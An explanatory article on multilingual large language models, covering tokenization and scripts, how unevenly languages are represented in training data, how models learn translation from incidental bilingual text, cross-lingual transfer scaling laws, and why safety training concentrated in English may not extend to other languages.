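# Multilingual ability in large language models: translation, scripts and uneven safety

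## What does a language model learn from, and in which languages?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to read and write text by training on a very large collection of documents. Most of those documents are usually in English, but the model can still converse in Hindi, summarise a Korean contract and translate between the two languages. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help building a weapon, and they do most of this training in English too. Researchers study which other languages a model can use after both kinds of training, how well it uses them, and whether it behaves as safely in them as it does in English.

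### Prediction first, safety later

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a common word or a fragment of a rarer one, from a fixed list that developers call the vocabulary. The program that cuts text into tokens is the tokenizer. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. Training compares those probabilities with the token that really came next, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the real token would have received a higher probability. Over a text of T tokens, training pushes down this average:

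loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given all the tokens before it. A token the model assigned a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, while one it assigned a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6.

The formula has no term for language and weights every token equally, so if Tamil makes up 0.1% of the training text, it accounts for 0.1% of the sum. Cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language improves performance in another, partly compensates for this small share.

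Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns only to predict text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi on six models that it released with their training data, describes this stage in unusual detail. The largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. AI systems had generated about 10 trillion of those tokens. The developers then continued training with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, which included more long documents, reasoning and examples of following instructions. They call this stage mid-training.

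After pretraining, a model continues a text in whatever way its training data make likely, and some of the likely continuations are harmful. Developers change this behavior in the later stages of training, together called post-training. Much of post-training has little to do with safety. The K2-Horizon team, for example, used it largely to improve search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and to answer the others well.

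After pretraining, a language model learns from examples and preference judgments. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict the answers. In preference training, the model learns from scores that tell better answers from worse ones. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes both steps for the Swiss model of that name. Its developers fine-tuned it on about four million examples, then collected answers from several models to some 453,000 further prompts. For most prompts, a separate reward model scored the answers by estimating how people would rate them. For the 72,698 prompts on contested topics, another language model graded the answers from 1 to 9 against a written charter of eleven articles, one of which concerns preventing harm. Training then made high-scoring answers more probable.

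### Languages, scripts and bytes

A script is a writing system, such as Latin, Cyrillic, Devanagari or Ethiopic, and one language may use several. Hindi speakers normally write their word for water in Devanagari, as पानी, but many would type "pani" in a text message. The word and its pronunciation stay the same. Rewriting text in another script like this is called transliteration, or romanisation if the new script is Latin. Many languages can also share one script, as Hindi, Marathi and Nepali do with Devanagari.

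A computer stores the two spellings as entirely different numbers. Unicode, the international standard for text, gives every character a number called a code point. The Latin letter p is number 112 and the Devanagari प is number 2346. UTF-8, the usual format for storing code points, turns each one into one to four bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Unaccented Latin letters take one byte, Cyrillic and Arabic letters generally two, and Devanagari, Tamil and most Chinese characters three. So "pani" takes four bytes, while पानी, which also has four code points, takes twelve. Such differences are one reason the same sentence can take more tokens in some scripts than in others.

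Unicode has nearly replaced the older text formats that each served one language or script. In an early 2025 crawl, Common Crawl, a foundation that archives the public web, found the Japanese format EUC-JP on 0.13% of pages and the Chinese format Big5 on 0.05%. Developers can therefore use a single tokenizer for text from almost any website.

A high-resource language has a lot of digital text available for training, and a low-resource language has little. The terms don't refer to the number of speakers, and no agreed threshold separates them. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) follows a common grouping in which Italian and Vietnamese are high-resource, Arabic and Korean are medium-resource, and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese are low-resource. Bengali is in the lowest group even though it has several times as many speakers as Italian. Romansh, a national language of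 Switzerland, is low-resource because it has only about 60,000 speakers.

The kind of text also differs between languages. In *Omnilingual MT*, a Meta project to translate 1,600 languages, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) observe that large multilingual collections contain too much formal and religious writing and too little colloquial language and dialect. A model's training text in a small language may be mainly Bible translations.

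### How unequal the text is

Most of the large public training collections start from Common Crawl, whose October 2026 archive alone holds 2.16 billion web pages. Common Crawl lists well-known collections that other organisations have filtered from its archives, including Google's C4 and MADLAD-400 and Hugging Face's FineWeb. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the two shares.

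| Language | Share of web pages | Share of speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.28 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.39 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.17 |

Per speaker, then, English has about thirteen times as many pages as Arabic. These are large languages with states, newspapers and universities behind them, and the amount of text drops quickly for languages further down the list. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) reports that in MADLAD-400, a dataset covering more than 400 languages, Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili each have less than 0.3% as many tokens as English.

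*TokEval* (2026), a study of tokenizers, shows how unequal the amounts of training text can be, even among languages with a fair presence online. Its training mixture included text in 30 languages from FineWeb2, the multilingual companion to FineWeb. Russian supplied 18.1% of all the bytes and Tamil about 0.1%, a 266-fold difference. The gap is wider in letters, perhaps 400-fold, because a Tamil letter takes three bytes and a Cyrillic one takes two. However, the mixture overstates Russian's lead, since Russian makes up 54% of its multilingual bytes but 33% of the bytes for the same 30 languages in FineWeb2.

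FineWeb2, the largest openly available multilingual web collection, contains 1,811 of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages, or about a quarter. Hernández-Cano and colleagues count 1,868 pairs of language and script in it, so at most 57 of its languages appear in more than one script.

Developers choose how much of this text to use, and many do not disclose the amounts. Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, but *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) notes that the language proportions remain unpublished. More is known about older models. *MEXA* (2024), a study of English-centred models, reports that English made up more than 92% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 89.7% for Meta's Llama 2, while Ukrainian made up 0.07% of Llama 2's. Non-English tokens made up 8% of the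 training data for Llama 3, released in 2024.

Some newer models train on much more non-English text. About 40% of the data for Apertus, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, was in languages other than English, and it included all 1,811 languages of FineWeb2. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the Korean model's initial training mixture as 72.7% English and 8.3% code, which leaves at most 19% for all other languages.

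But there is no general move away from English. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes Ling 2.0, a model family pretrained mostly on English and Chinese, with a separate multilingual portion of about 30 languages making up 4% of the data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on a model from the chip maker NVIDIA, lists 19 languages in its multilingual data. These make up about 5% of the mixture, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), which describes a model meant to serve German speakers. Its developers deliberately raised the share of German, to 7.2% in the first phase of pretraining.

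A small share of a very large collection can still be a lot of text. German's 7.2% amounts to about 1.65 trillion tokens, counting repeated passages. The languages to worry about are the dozens that together make up a few percent, with shares that fall from one language to the next much as they do between Russian and Tamil.

English's share of the training data also tends to grow during pretraining. In A.X K2, it rose to 90.2% in the last stage. Even in Apertus, the token counts for each stage imply that multilingual web text fell from about 41% of the available data at the start to about 33% at the end. Developers save their best material, which is mostly English, for the final stages. They may also have a reason to limit other languages. The Ling 2.0 team found that lower-quality text in Slavic and some other languages, especially Arabic and Japanese, could considerably lower the model's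 scores on English and Chinese tests. Developers could respond by collecting better Arabic and Japanese text, but it is easier to use less text in those languages.

### Safety training covers fewer languages

NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, including data in eleven languages besides English, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Its supervised fine-tuning data included about 135,000 safety examples: some 45,000 in English and 15,000 each in German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. The safety set had no examples in the other five pretraining languages, which were Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese.

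The developers produced all the non-English examples by machine-translating the English ones. They then translated the results back into English and discarded any whose meaning had drifted too far from the original, which removed 10–15% per language. The method is cheap and keeps the examples parallel across languages, but it limits the French examples, for instance, to things that someone thought to ask in English.

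Apertus went much further, with 149 languages in its post-training data, though that is about a twelfth of the number in its pretraining data. Most of the post-training data teaches the model to follow instructions and answer questions. Its developers had classifiers for nine languages when they filtered toxic pages out of the pretraining text. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), on a European model built for 35 languages, reports a similar narrowing. English makes up 60% of the 10.6 million post-training examples, the other 34 languages share 20%, and the rest is code, mathematics and science.

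Public data for safety training is mostly in English, so it would not help most developers do better in other languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey of 144 safety datasets in which 113, or 78.5%, were in English alone. The leading companies also have private data, but they publish little about it. The best evidence on their practice comes from their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) says that safety training rarely takes place outside English, and then only in a handful of high-resource languages. The brief gives no figures for individual companies, but the Forum has no obvious motive to make its members look worse than they are.

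A model can therefore learn to understand requests in a language even if its developers never showed it a refusal in that language. Its safe behaviour may not extend to every language it understands.

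## How does a model learn to translate without being taught to?

Before large language models, developers built translation systems from parallel text, which is the same content in two languages, usually matched sentence by sentence. One standard French–English collection has about 41 million sentence pairs. The system received the French sentence, and training adjusted its parameters until it produced something close to the English one. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google described in 2022, instead learned to predict the next token in 780 billion tokens of conversations, web pages, books and code. Its developers didn't deliberately include any translation examples, but it could still translate, especially into English.

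Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) proposed in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* that models learn to translate from translations that happen to be in their training data. The web contains many translations written for human readers, such as thesis abstracts in two languages and holiday listings aimed at foreigners. The paper uses the term "incidental bilingualism" for the unplanned presence of more than one language within a single training passage. Much later work builds on this explanation.

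### How a web page becomes a translation lesson

Suppose that a small museum in Spain has a web page with these two lines:

> The museum closes at noon on Mondays.
> El museo cierra a mediodía los lunes.

During pretraining, the model has to predict the word after "El museo cierra a", with "noon" in the English line a few tokens earlier. From the Spanish alone, the most likely next word is "las", as in "a las cinco" (at five o'clock). A model that ignored the English line might give "mediodía" a probability of 0.02, which would add 3.9 to the loss. A model whose parameters connect "noon" with "mediodía" might give that word a probability of 0.6 and add only 0.5. (A real tokenizer might split the word into several tokens, but the principle is the same.) Because the connection lowers the loss, training strengthens it. The same happens a few tokens later with "Mondays" and "lunes".

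Some pages in the training data contain a passage and its translation. They aren't labeled as translation exercises, and the model learns to predict the next token on them as it does on any other page. After training on enough of these pages, the model tends to continue a half-finished translation correctly. A user who types an English sentence followed by "Spanish:" gives the model a similar half-finished translation to continue.

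But a page like this teaches the model to translate only from English into Spanish. The English line comes first, so the model has to predict it without seeing the Spanish. To learn to translate from Spanish into English, it needs pages where the Spanish comes first.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, measured how much a translation helps with prediction. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on English documents and their French machine translations, without putting the two versions side by side. They then had it predict French news sentences after either the matching English passage or an unrelated one of the same length. Compared with the unrelated passage, the matching one lowered the loss by about 0.35 bits per byte, which makes the correct text of a 100-byte French sentence tens of billions of times more probable.

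### What PaLM's training text contained

Briakou and colleagues searched PaLM's training text for passages that combined English with any of 44 other languages. Each passage was a document, or part of one, of up to 2,048 tokens. They used a language tagger to label every token, and counted a passage as bilingual if it had at least ten consecutive English tokens and at least five consecutive tokens in the other language. About 1.4% of passages were bilingual.

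Most of these were not translations. The researchers read a sample of 100 English–French passages. Twenty contained translations, and another 20 had related content, such as a forum discussion of how to phrase an apology in French. Fifty-five had no translation. Some of these were conversations that switched language, some cited French titles, and some were pages where unrelated English and French text appeared together. The other five were tagging errors.

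To count the translations, the researchers split the bilingual passages into sentences and ran them through LaBSE, a model that converts sentences into lists of numbers. Sentences that mean the same thing get similar lists, even in different languages. The researchers paired each sentence with its closest match in the other language and discarded pairs whose lists were too different. They found at least one translated pair in 0.34% of all passages. They put the total at over 30 million pairs, although their counts for the individual languages add up to about 28 million. The true number is probably higher, because they counted only whole sentences translated to or from English.

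French, German and Spanish accounted for nearly two-thirds of the pairs. Tamil had about 41,000 and Gujarati about 5,300. Across the 44 languages, the number of passages with translations closely followed the amount of ordinary text in the language, with a correlation of 0.94. This makes it hard to separate the effects of the two in finished models. If a model translates French better than Gujarati, it may be because it was trained on more French translations or simply on more French.

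The pairs were good enough to train a conventional translation system. A French-to-English system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 on BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. A system trained on the same number of pairs from the standard collection scored 38.1.

PaLM had also learned how translations are laid out on the web, where many are labelled with the language's name and a colon. Researchers had prompted PaLM with English names, such as "Greek:", but pages in smaller languages more often used the language's own name, as in "Ελληνικά:". When Briakou and colleagues switched to these names, translations out of English improved by an average of 14 points on chrF, which scores translations by matching characters. PaLM had often replied in the wrong language, but with the new prompts it used the right one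 97% of the time, up from 69%. The names made no difference when the prompt also included five example translations.

### Taking the translations out

Briakou and colleagues tested whether the translations caused the ability by training smaller models on about 100 billion tokens of PaLM's data. They trained some models on the full mixture. For others, they replaced the examples that contained translation pairs, 0.5% of the total, with other bilingual text. The table gives average BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian.

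| Model size | Examples in the prompt | With translations | Without translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion parameters | 5 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0 | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | 5 | 30.4 | 27.4 |

The smaller model lost more than half its score when it was given no examples. The larger one lost no more than a tenth, with or without examples. It may have relied less on translations because it could connect the languages in some other way. Or it may have learned more from the translations that the filter had missed and the other bilingual text that remained. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Even an 8-billion-parameter model trained on supposedly English-only text scored 17.3 on these four languages without examples, though it could translate only from languages in Latin script. Its training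 text still contained some foreign text that the tagger had mistaken for English, and languages that share a script also share many similar words.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a stricter version of this test. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of English and 60 billion of French, German or Spanish, so neither language was short of ordinary text. When they removed every document they could identify as mixing the two languages, about 2% of the total, the average BLEU score fell from 22.3 to 9.8 with five examples in each prompt.

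The researchers then restored one kind of document at a time. Restoring only the parallel documents brought the score back up to 20.2. Parallel documents make up about 14% of the bilingual documents, or about 0.3% of the whole corpus, which is close to their share in PaLM's data. Documents that mix languages without translating are five times as common, but restoring only those raised the score to just 12.4.

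Models trained without bilingual documents wrote German less than half the time when asked for it, and mostly repeated the English instead. When they did write German, their translations scored less than half as high as those of the model trained on all the data. They usually kept the gist but lost the details. For example, in a sentence about a man who is a hero to his kids, "kids" became "Familie" (family), while the full model wrote "Kinder" (children). Removing the documents made little difference on tests of reasoning and comprehension.

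This is good evidence that small models get most of their translation skill from a tiny number of translated documents. But the four languages are related and share a script. A similar experiment with English and Thai might leave a model with less than 9.8 BLEU.

### Adding parallel text on purpose

If a little accidental parallel text helps so much, adding more should presumably help further. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) tested this in *Just Go Parallel*, training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on up to 167 billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a mainly English web collection with only 0.12% Chinese and 0.19% Indonesian. They added 4.5 billion tokens of parallel text, drawn from 34 million Chinese–English and 54 million Indonesian–English sentence pairs. They varied where in the training text the pairs appeared and kept the total amount of text nearly constant. The table shows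 BLEU scores with five examples in the prompt.

| Added text | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chinese and Indonesian sentences only, throughout | 2.5 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Both halves of each pair, but separated, throughout | 3.3 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Pairs side by side, at the start | 25.4 | 21.0 | 18.6 | 7.1 |
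| Pairs side by side, throughout | 31.8 | 33.7 | 23.2 | 12.5 |
| Pairs side by side, at the end | 41.5 | 39.1 | 32.6 | 15.2 |

The most informative comparison is between the third and fifth rows. Those two models trained on the same sentences for the same length of time, but only one was given each sentence next to its translation. That model scored nearly ten times as high when translating from English into Indonesian. Similarly, if the two lines in the museum example were separated, "noon" would no longer be there when the model had to predict "mediodía".

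The model that got the parallel text at the start of training scored higher than it would have at the end, because the researchers tested the best saved version of each model. Its later versions completely lost the ability to translate after the parallel text ran out. Training on around 160 billion more tokens of mostly English text overwrote what the model had learned, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

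Qorib and colleagues also trained models on pairs in only one direction, again at the end of training. The English-to-Indonesian model scored 44.2 without any examples in the prompt, almost as high as NLLB, a dedicated translation model of similar size from Meta. From Indonesian to English it scored 0.07, worse than the model trained with no parallel text. That fits the museum example, in which the model is only trained to predict the second line from the first.

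Adding pairs in both directions at the end also improved common-sense reasoning in Chinese and Indonesian, but average accuracy in English fell slightly, from 50.4% to 49.1%. Because training is expensive, the researchers ran each version only once, so small differences like this one may be due to chance. The near-zero scores in the first row are also weak evidence about whether translation requires parallel text, because that model had seen hardly any Chinese or Indonesian of any kind. It could not have written good Indonesian even if it understood the English perfectly.

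Huang and colleagues had much more parallel text and found that using it first worked better than saving it for the end. They trained models for 100 billion tokens on documents joined to their machine translations, then for 20 billion tokens on the same kind of documents sampled separately. The English–French model averaged 34.0 BLEU across both directions, compared with 22.3 when the order was reversed. For English and Swahili, the scores were 13.2 and 1.5.

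These results don't necessarily conflict. The early parallel text in *Just Go Parallel* came before a very long stretch of mostly English, whereas Huang and colleagues followed theirs with a short stretch that still contained both languages, so their model probably had little opportunity to forget. Their models that trained on separate documents throughout did worse, at 19.3 for French and 9.1 for Swahili, but the documents may not explain the whole difference. The two-stage runs also gradually reduced the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), which can improve a model by itself, and the single-stage runs didn't. Scores from a single point in training can also be misleading. The English–French model that trained on joined documents throughout scored 0.2 after 80 billion tokens and 14.2 after 120 billion.

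### Imitation or shared meaning?

Models can translate sentences that never appeared in their training text, so they are not just retrieving stored translations. Qorib and colleagues, for instance, checked that none of their test data was in the training set. But a model could still have learned to translate entirely from example translations, by working out which words correspond and how to combine them.

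Alternatively, the model may link languages through shared meaning. "Noon" and "mediodía" appear in similar contexts, near mentions of lunch, opening hours and the number 12. Since a model has a limited number of parameters, it can often predict both languages better by using some of the same parameters for both words. It might then be able to translate one word into the other without having seen them together.

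*The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can make such links in an artificial case. The researchers created a second copy of English by giving every token a duplicate with a different number, and randomly assigned each training passage to one copy or the other. The two "languages" shared no tokens, and the training text contained no translations between them. When each copy made up half of the text, the model barely connected them. When one copy made up 90%, the model predicted the rarer copy about as well as a model that had trained on twice as much of that copy and nothing else. But the two copies had identical grammar and matched word for word, which makes the task far easier than with real languages. With English and French, the researchers couldn't establish that imbalance had the same effect, and they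 didn't test translation.

There is some evidence of shared meaning between real languages too. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models on English and Finnish, with between 0% and 5% parallel text. The internal representations of the two languages were about equally well aligned in all four. This does not necessarily conflict with the collapse in translation that Shao and colleagues saw, because Leino and Tiedemann measured alignment, not translation quality. Shao and colleagues measured both, and found that removing bilingual documents only slightly weakened the alignment of whole sentences but greatly weakened that of individual words. Such a model would represent roughly what a sentence means but have trouble producing the exact words for it in another language.

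Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages without deliberately adding parallel text, and saved it 200 times during training. They tested it by giving it five example translations and then a new word to translate. At first it often just repeated a word from the prompt, which is sometimes correct, since "ala" means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian. It started to translate words that had no tokens in common with their translations only after about 11 billion tokens of training.

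How often the two words in a pair appeared close together, combined with how often each appeared overall, explained only 8.7% of the variation in when the model first got the pair right. If the model were learning such pairs from translations, we might expect it to learn a pair sooner when the words had often appeared together, so this result counts against the idea that it simply memorises words it sees side by side. However, the researchers counted only words within 150 characters of each other. Briakou and colleagues found that most of the translations in PaLM's data were in separate paragraphs, where such a narrow window would often miss them. Qorib and colleagues used a window of 2,048 tokens and found that their model translated words more accurately if they had appeared near their translations, even among words of similar frequency.

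Both explanations seem to be right about different parts of the skill. Ordinary text in two languages seems to be enough for a model to connect their meanings, at least roughly. Translated text teaches it the precise words and how to switch languages when asked for a translation. This account is fairly well supported for models with one or two billion parameters. Results from smaller models related to PaLM suggest that larger models depend less on translated text, but none of these experiments used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and leading models are far larger.

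Many developers now deliberately include parallel text in pretraining, as Google did for PaLM 2 and Gemma 3. Machine translation has also made parallel text much more plentiful. Huang and colleagues point to FineTranslations, a public collection with more than a trillion tokens of English translated from the other languages of FineWeb2. But machine translation can supply this text only for languages that existing systems translate reasonably well. For the smallest languages, a model still has to learn from whatever bilingual pages people have written.

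## When does training on one language help another?

A model can also get better at a small language by training on ordinary text in larger ones. Much of what it learns from Spanish, such as the names of cities or the usual order of a news story, helps it predict Portuguese too. But the model uses the same parameters for both languages, so training on one can make it worse at the other, an effect researchers call interference.

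Longpre and colleagues measured both transfer and interference in ATLAS, the largest public study of multilingual pretraining. They ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and tested the models in 48 languages. They used the results to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. Developers need such formulas because they can't afford to train a full-size model many times to compare mixtures of languages.

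### What text in another language is worth

For a chosen target language, ATLAS predicts the loss on new text as follows:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nothing can predict every next word. N is the number of parameters, and the second term shrinks as it grows. D is the effective amount of training text, which does the same for the third term. The researchers chose the values of E, A, B, α and β that best matched their experiments. For a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 42 billion tokens of English alone, the three terms come to about 0.67, 0.07 and 0.17. Such a model would gain more from extra text than from extra parameters. (These figures use an adjusted loss that allows comparison between languages, not the plain average per token.)

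The effective amount of text includes other languages, but at a discount:

D = S(target language) + τ₁·S(language 1) + τ₂·S(language 2) + τ₃·S(language 3) + τₒ·S(all other text)

Each τ is a transfer weight. If the target were Swahili and English had a weight of 0.05, then 20 billion English tokens would count as one billion Swahili tokens. ATLAS has separate weights for the three languages that most often appeared alongside the target in the experiments, and a single weight for all other languages.

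S is a saturation function, which reduces the value of repeated text. Let U be the number of different tokens available in a language and T the number the model trains on, including repeats. As long as T is no larger than U, S is simply T. Beyond that:

S = U · [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(T/U − 1))) / λ]

The constant λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. Suppose a language has 1 billion tokens of text, a developer trains on all of it five times, and λ is 0.5. Then S is 1 + (1 − e^(−2))/0.5, or 2.73 billion tokens. The second pass adds 0.79 billion effective tokens, and the fifth adds only 0.18 billion. The total would stay below 3 billion however many passes the developer made.

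The effect on the loss depends on β, which Longpre and colleagues estimate at 0.26 for models trained only on Swahili. With that value, five times as much text, without repeats, would shrink the last term of the formula by 34%, while five passes over the same text would shrink it by 23%.

A smaller λ makes repetition more useful. At 0.1, the five passes would be worth 4.3 billion tokens. Longpre and colleagues don't report the value they fitted, but 0.1 may be more realistic. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* that earlier work found a few passes over the same text nearly as valuable as new text. Even with a low λ, though, small languages reach the limit of what repetition can add. ATLAS had about 770 million tokens of Swahili, so training on 42 billion would take about 55 passes. With a λ of 0.1, those passes would be worth at most 8.5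 billion tokens.

Dag and colleagues also tested whether correcting for repeated text improves predictions. They trained a large model on 200 languages and had to repeat the text for many of them. The correction reduced their formula's typical error on this model from 0.32 to 0.17.

Text in other languages becomes more attractive when a language has little text of its own. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) tested this with a limited supply of Arabic and models of up to 1.43 billion parameters. Adding English text improved the models more than searching for better training settings did. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Sedova, Seto and colleagues ran more than 2,000 experiments to find the right balance, including some that mixed 50 million German tokens with plentiful English. Too small a share of German gave the model too little training on it. Raising the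 share too far meant repeating the same passages until the model overfitted, learning those passages but getting worse at new German text. The English text partly protected against overfitting.

### How well does the formula work?

Longpre and colleagues tested ATLAS on language mixtures they had not used to fit it. It explained 82% of the variation in loss, compared with 70% for an earlier multilingual formula. Without the separate weights for individual languages, ATLAS explained only 66%. So loss depends on which other languages are in the mixture, not just on how much text they add.

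However, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, got poor results when they used ATLAS to choose a mixture. They trained 243-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens in ten languages. The ATLAS mixture had a total loss of 25.35, worse than the 24.44 from giving every language an equal share and the 24.11 from their own method. The ATLAS mixture was 28% Japanese and only 1.5% English, which is odd given how helpful English was in the original study. Cao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and the ATLAS team might have applied it differently. Still, a formula that predicts the loss of typical mixtures well can go wrong when a developer uses it to search for an unusual one.

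### Which languages help most?

To measure transfer between two languages, Longpre and colleagues compared a model trained only on the target language with one trained on equal amounts of the target and a source language. Both had 2 billion parameters. They noted the first model's loss after 42 billion tokens, then counted how many tokens the second needed to reach the same loss. The bilingual transfer score is:

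score = (2 × tokens for the target-only model − tokens for the bilingual model) / tokens for the target-only model

For example, suppose a Spanish–Portuguese model matched the Portuguese-only model after 75.6 billion tokens. The score from Spanish to Portuguese would be (84 − 75.6)/42, or 0.2. Half of the 75.6 billion tokens were Portuguese, so the bilingual model needed 4.2 billion fewer Portuguese tokens than the Portuguese-only model. If it had needed 105 billion tokens in total instead, the score would be −0.5, and it would have used 10.5 billion more Portuguese tokens than the Portuguese-only model. A score of zero means the source language neither helped nor hurt.

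English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. Longpre and colleagues suggest that English, French and Spanish help so many languages because the web has so much good and varied text in them. Related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian or Indonesian and Malay, also helped each other. Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language.

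Language pairs that share a script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that don't. By the formula above, the average bilingual model needed about 47 billion tokens of the target language if the scripts matched and 50 billion if they differed, while the target-only model needed 42 billion. Sharing a language family also helped, but less than sharing a script. Longpre and colleagues think the main reason is that languages in the same script can share many of their tokens.

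Both averages are negative, so most languages interfered with each other. But a developer shouldn't necessarily train on Swahili alone. The score compares a Spanish token with another token of the target language, though for a small language the alternative to Spanish text is often a sentence the model has already seen dozens of times.

Transfer in one direction is also a poor predictor of transfer in the other. Across all pairs, the correlation between scores in the two directions was −0.11, or practically none. French and Spanish helped each other about equally, as did Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Farsi did not. Most pairs with similar scores in both directions shared a language family and a script.

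Most of these scores are estimates. The full table covers 1,444 combinations of 38 languages, but the researchers measured no more than 90 directly, all among ten widely used languages such as English, Chinese and Hindi. For the rest, they took a model already trained on 420 languages, trained it further on one language at a time, and recorded how its loss changed in the others. They then used a statistical model to convert these changes into transfer scores. The statistical model explained 85% of the variation in the measured scores, but Urdu and Pashto were not among the ten languages, so their results are less certain.

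Other studies support the broad pattern. *Interference Matrix* (2025), which tested encoders (models that represent text but don't generate it), also found that interference differs by direction and depends more clearly on script than on language family. Cao and colleagues trained two models on data that was half Chinese. Nearly all the rest was Japanese for one model and Spanish for the other. The model trained with Japanese was much better at Chinese. Neither Japanese nor Spanish is related to Chinese, but Japanese shares many written words with it.

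Training on a closely related language does not always help more than training on English. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on a mixture of mostly Slavic languages, plus either English or Russian. English and Russian worked about equally well when the added language made up no more than half of the text. Above half, when the other languages had very little text of their own, Russian was slightly better. Adding both English and Russian worked best.

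Transfer between languages also occurs during post-training. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) compared post-training in English alone with post-training in English and one other language, using models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. In 75% of cases, adding the second language improved results even in English. The typical gain was 3.4% on mathematics and 0.9% on calling other software.

### The curse of multilinguality

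A model has a limited number of parameters, so each language added to its training can make it worse at the others. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. To measure it, Longpre and colleagues trained models on between 4 and 50 languages, with an equal amount of text in each, and compared them with models trained on one language. They fitted another version of the scaling law, in which K is the number of languages and D is now the amount of text in the target language alone:

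loss = E + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

The fitted exponents on the number of languages were φ = 0.11 in the model-size term and ψ = −0.04 in the data term. With 50 languages instead of one, the model-size term is about 54% larger because the languages compete for parameters. The data term is about 14% smaller because the other languages make up for some missing text in the target language.

A developer can make up for the competition between languages with a larger model, more text or both. To support twice as many languages without raising the loss, Longpre and colleagues recommend a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total, which is 83% as much text per language as before. Training then takes nearly twice as much computing power, so the computing power needed grows almost in proportion to the number of languages.

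Increasing the model's size reduced the penalty more than increasing the amount of text did. The recommendation still calls for a bigger increase in text than in parameters because the new languages need text of their own. Transfer scores also improved with model size, slightly for languages that helped each other and much more for those that interfered. Training for longer made little difference to which pairs worked well together.

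Dag and colleagues tested the same idea in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, but use only a few for each token (one, in these experiments). This allows them to have far more parameters without much more computation per token. The researchers increased the number of training languages from 12 to 200, kept the amount of text in each of the original 12 the same, and measured the loss in those 12. The loss rose by 0.080 in an ordinary model but by only 0.014 in one with 32 experts, an 83% smaller rise. When they repeated the comparison for one model size with different random starting points, the rise was 66% to 84% smaller with experts.

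In the largest models tested, the extra languages at first improved performance on the original 12 and reduced it only later in training. This makes sense if text in other languages helps most while a model has seen little of the target language, and competition between languages for parameters matters more later.

When a model is expanded to more languages, its average loss on the original ones can recover while many of them remain worse off. Dag and colleagues expanded one model from 50 languages to 200 and used 1.92 times the original computing power to restore the average loss on the first 50. At that point, 32 of the 50 were still worse than before. Restoring all 50 took 2.32 times the original computing power.

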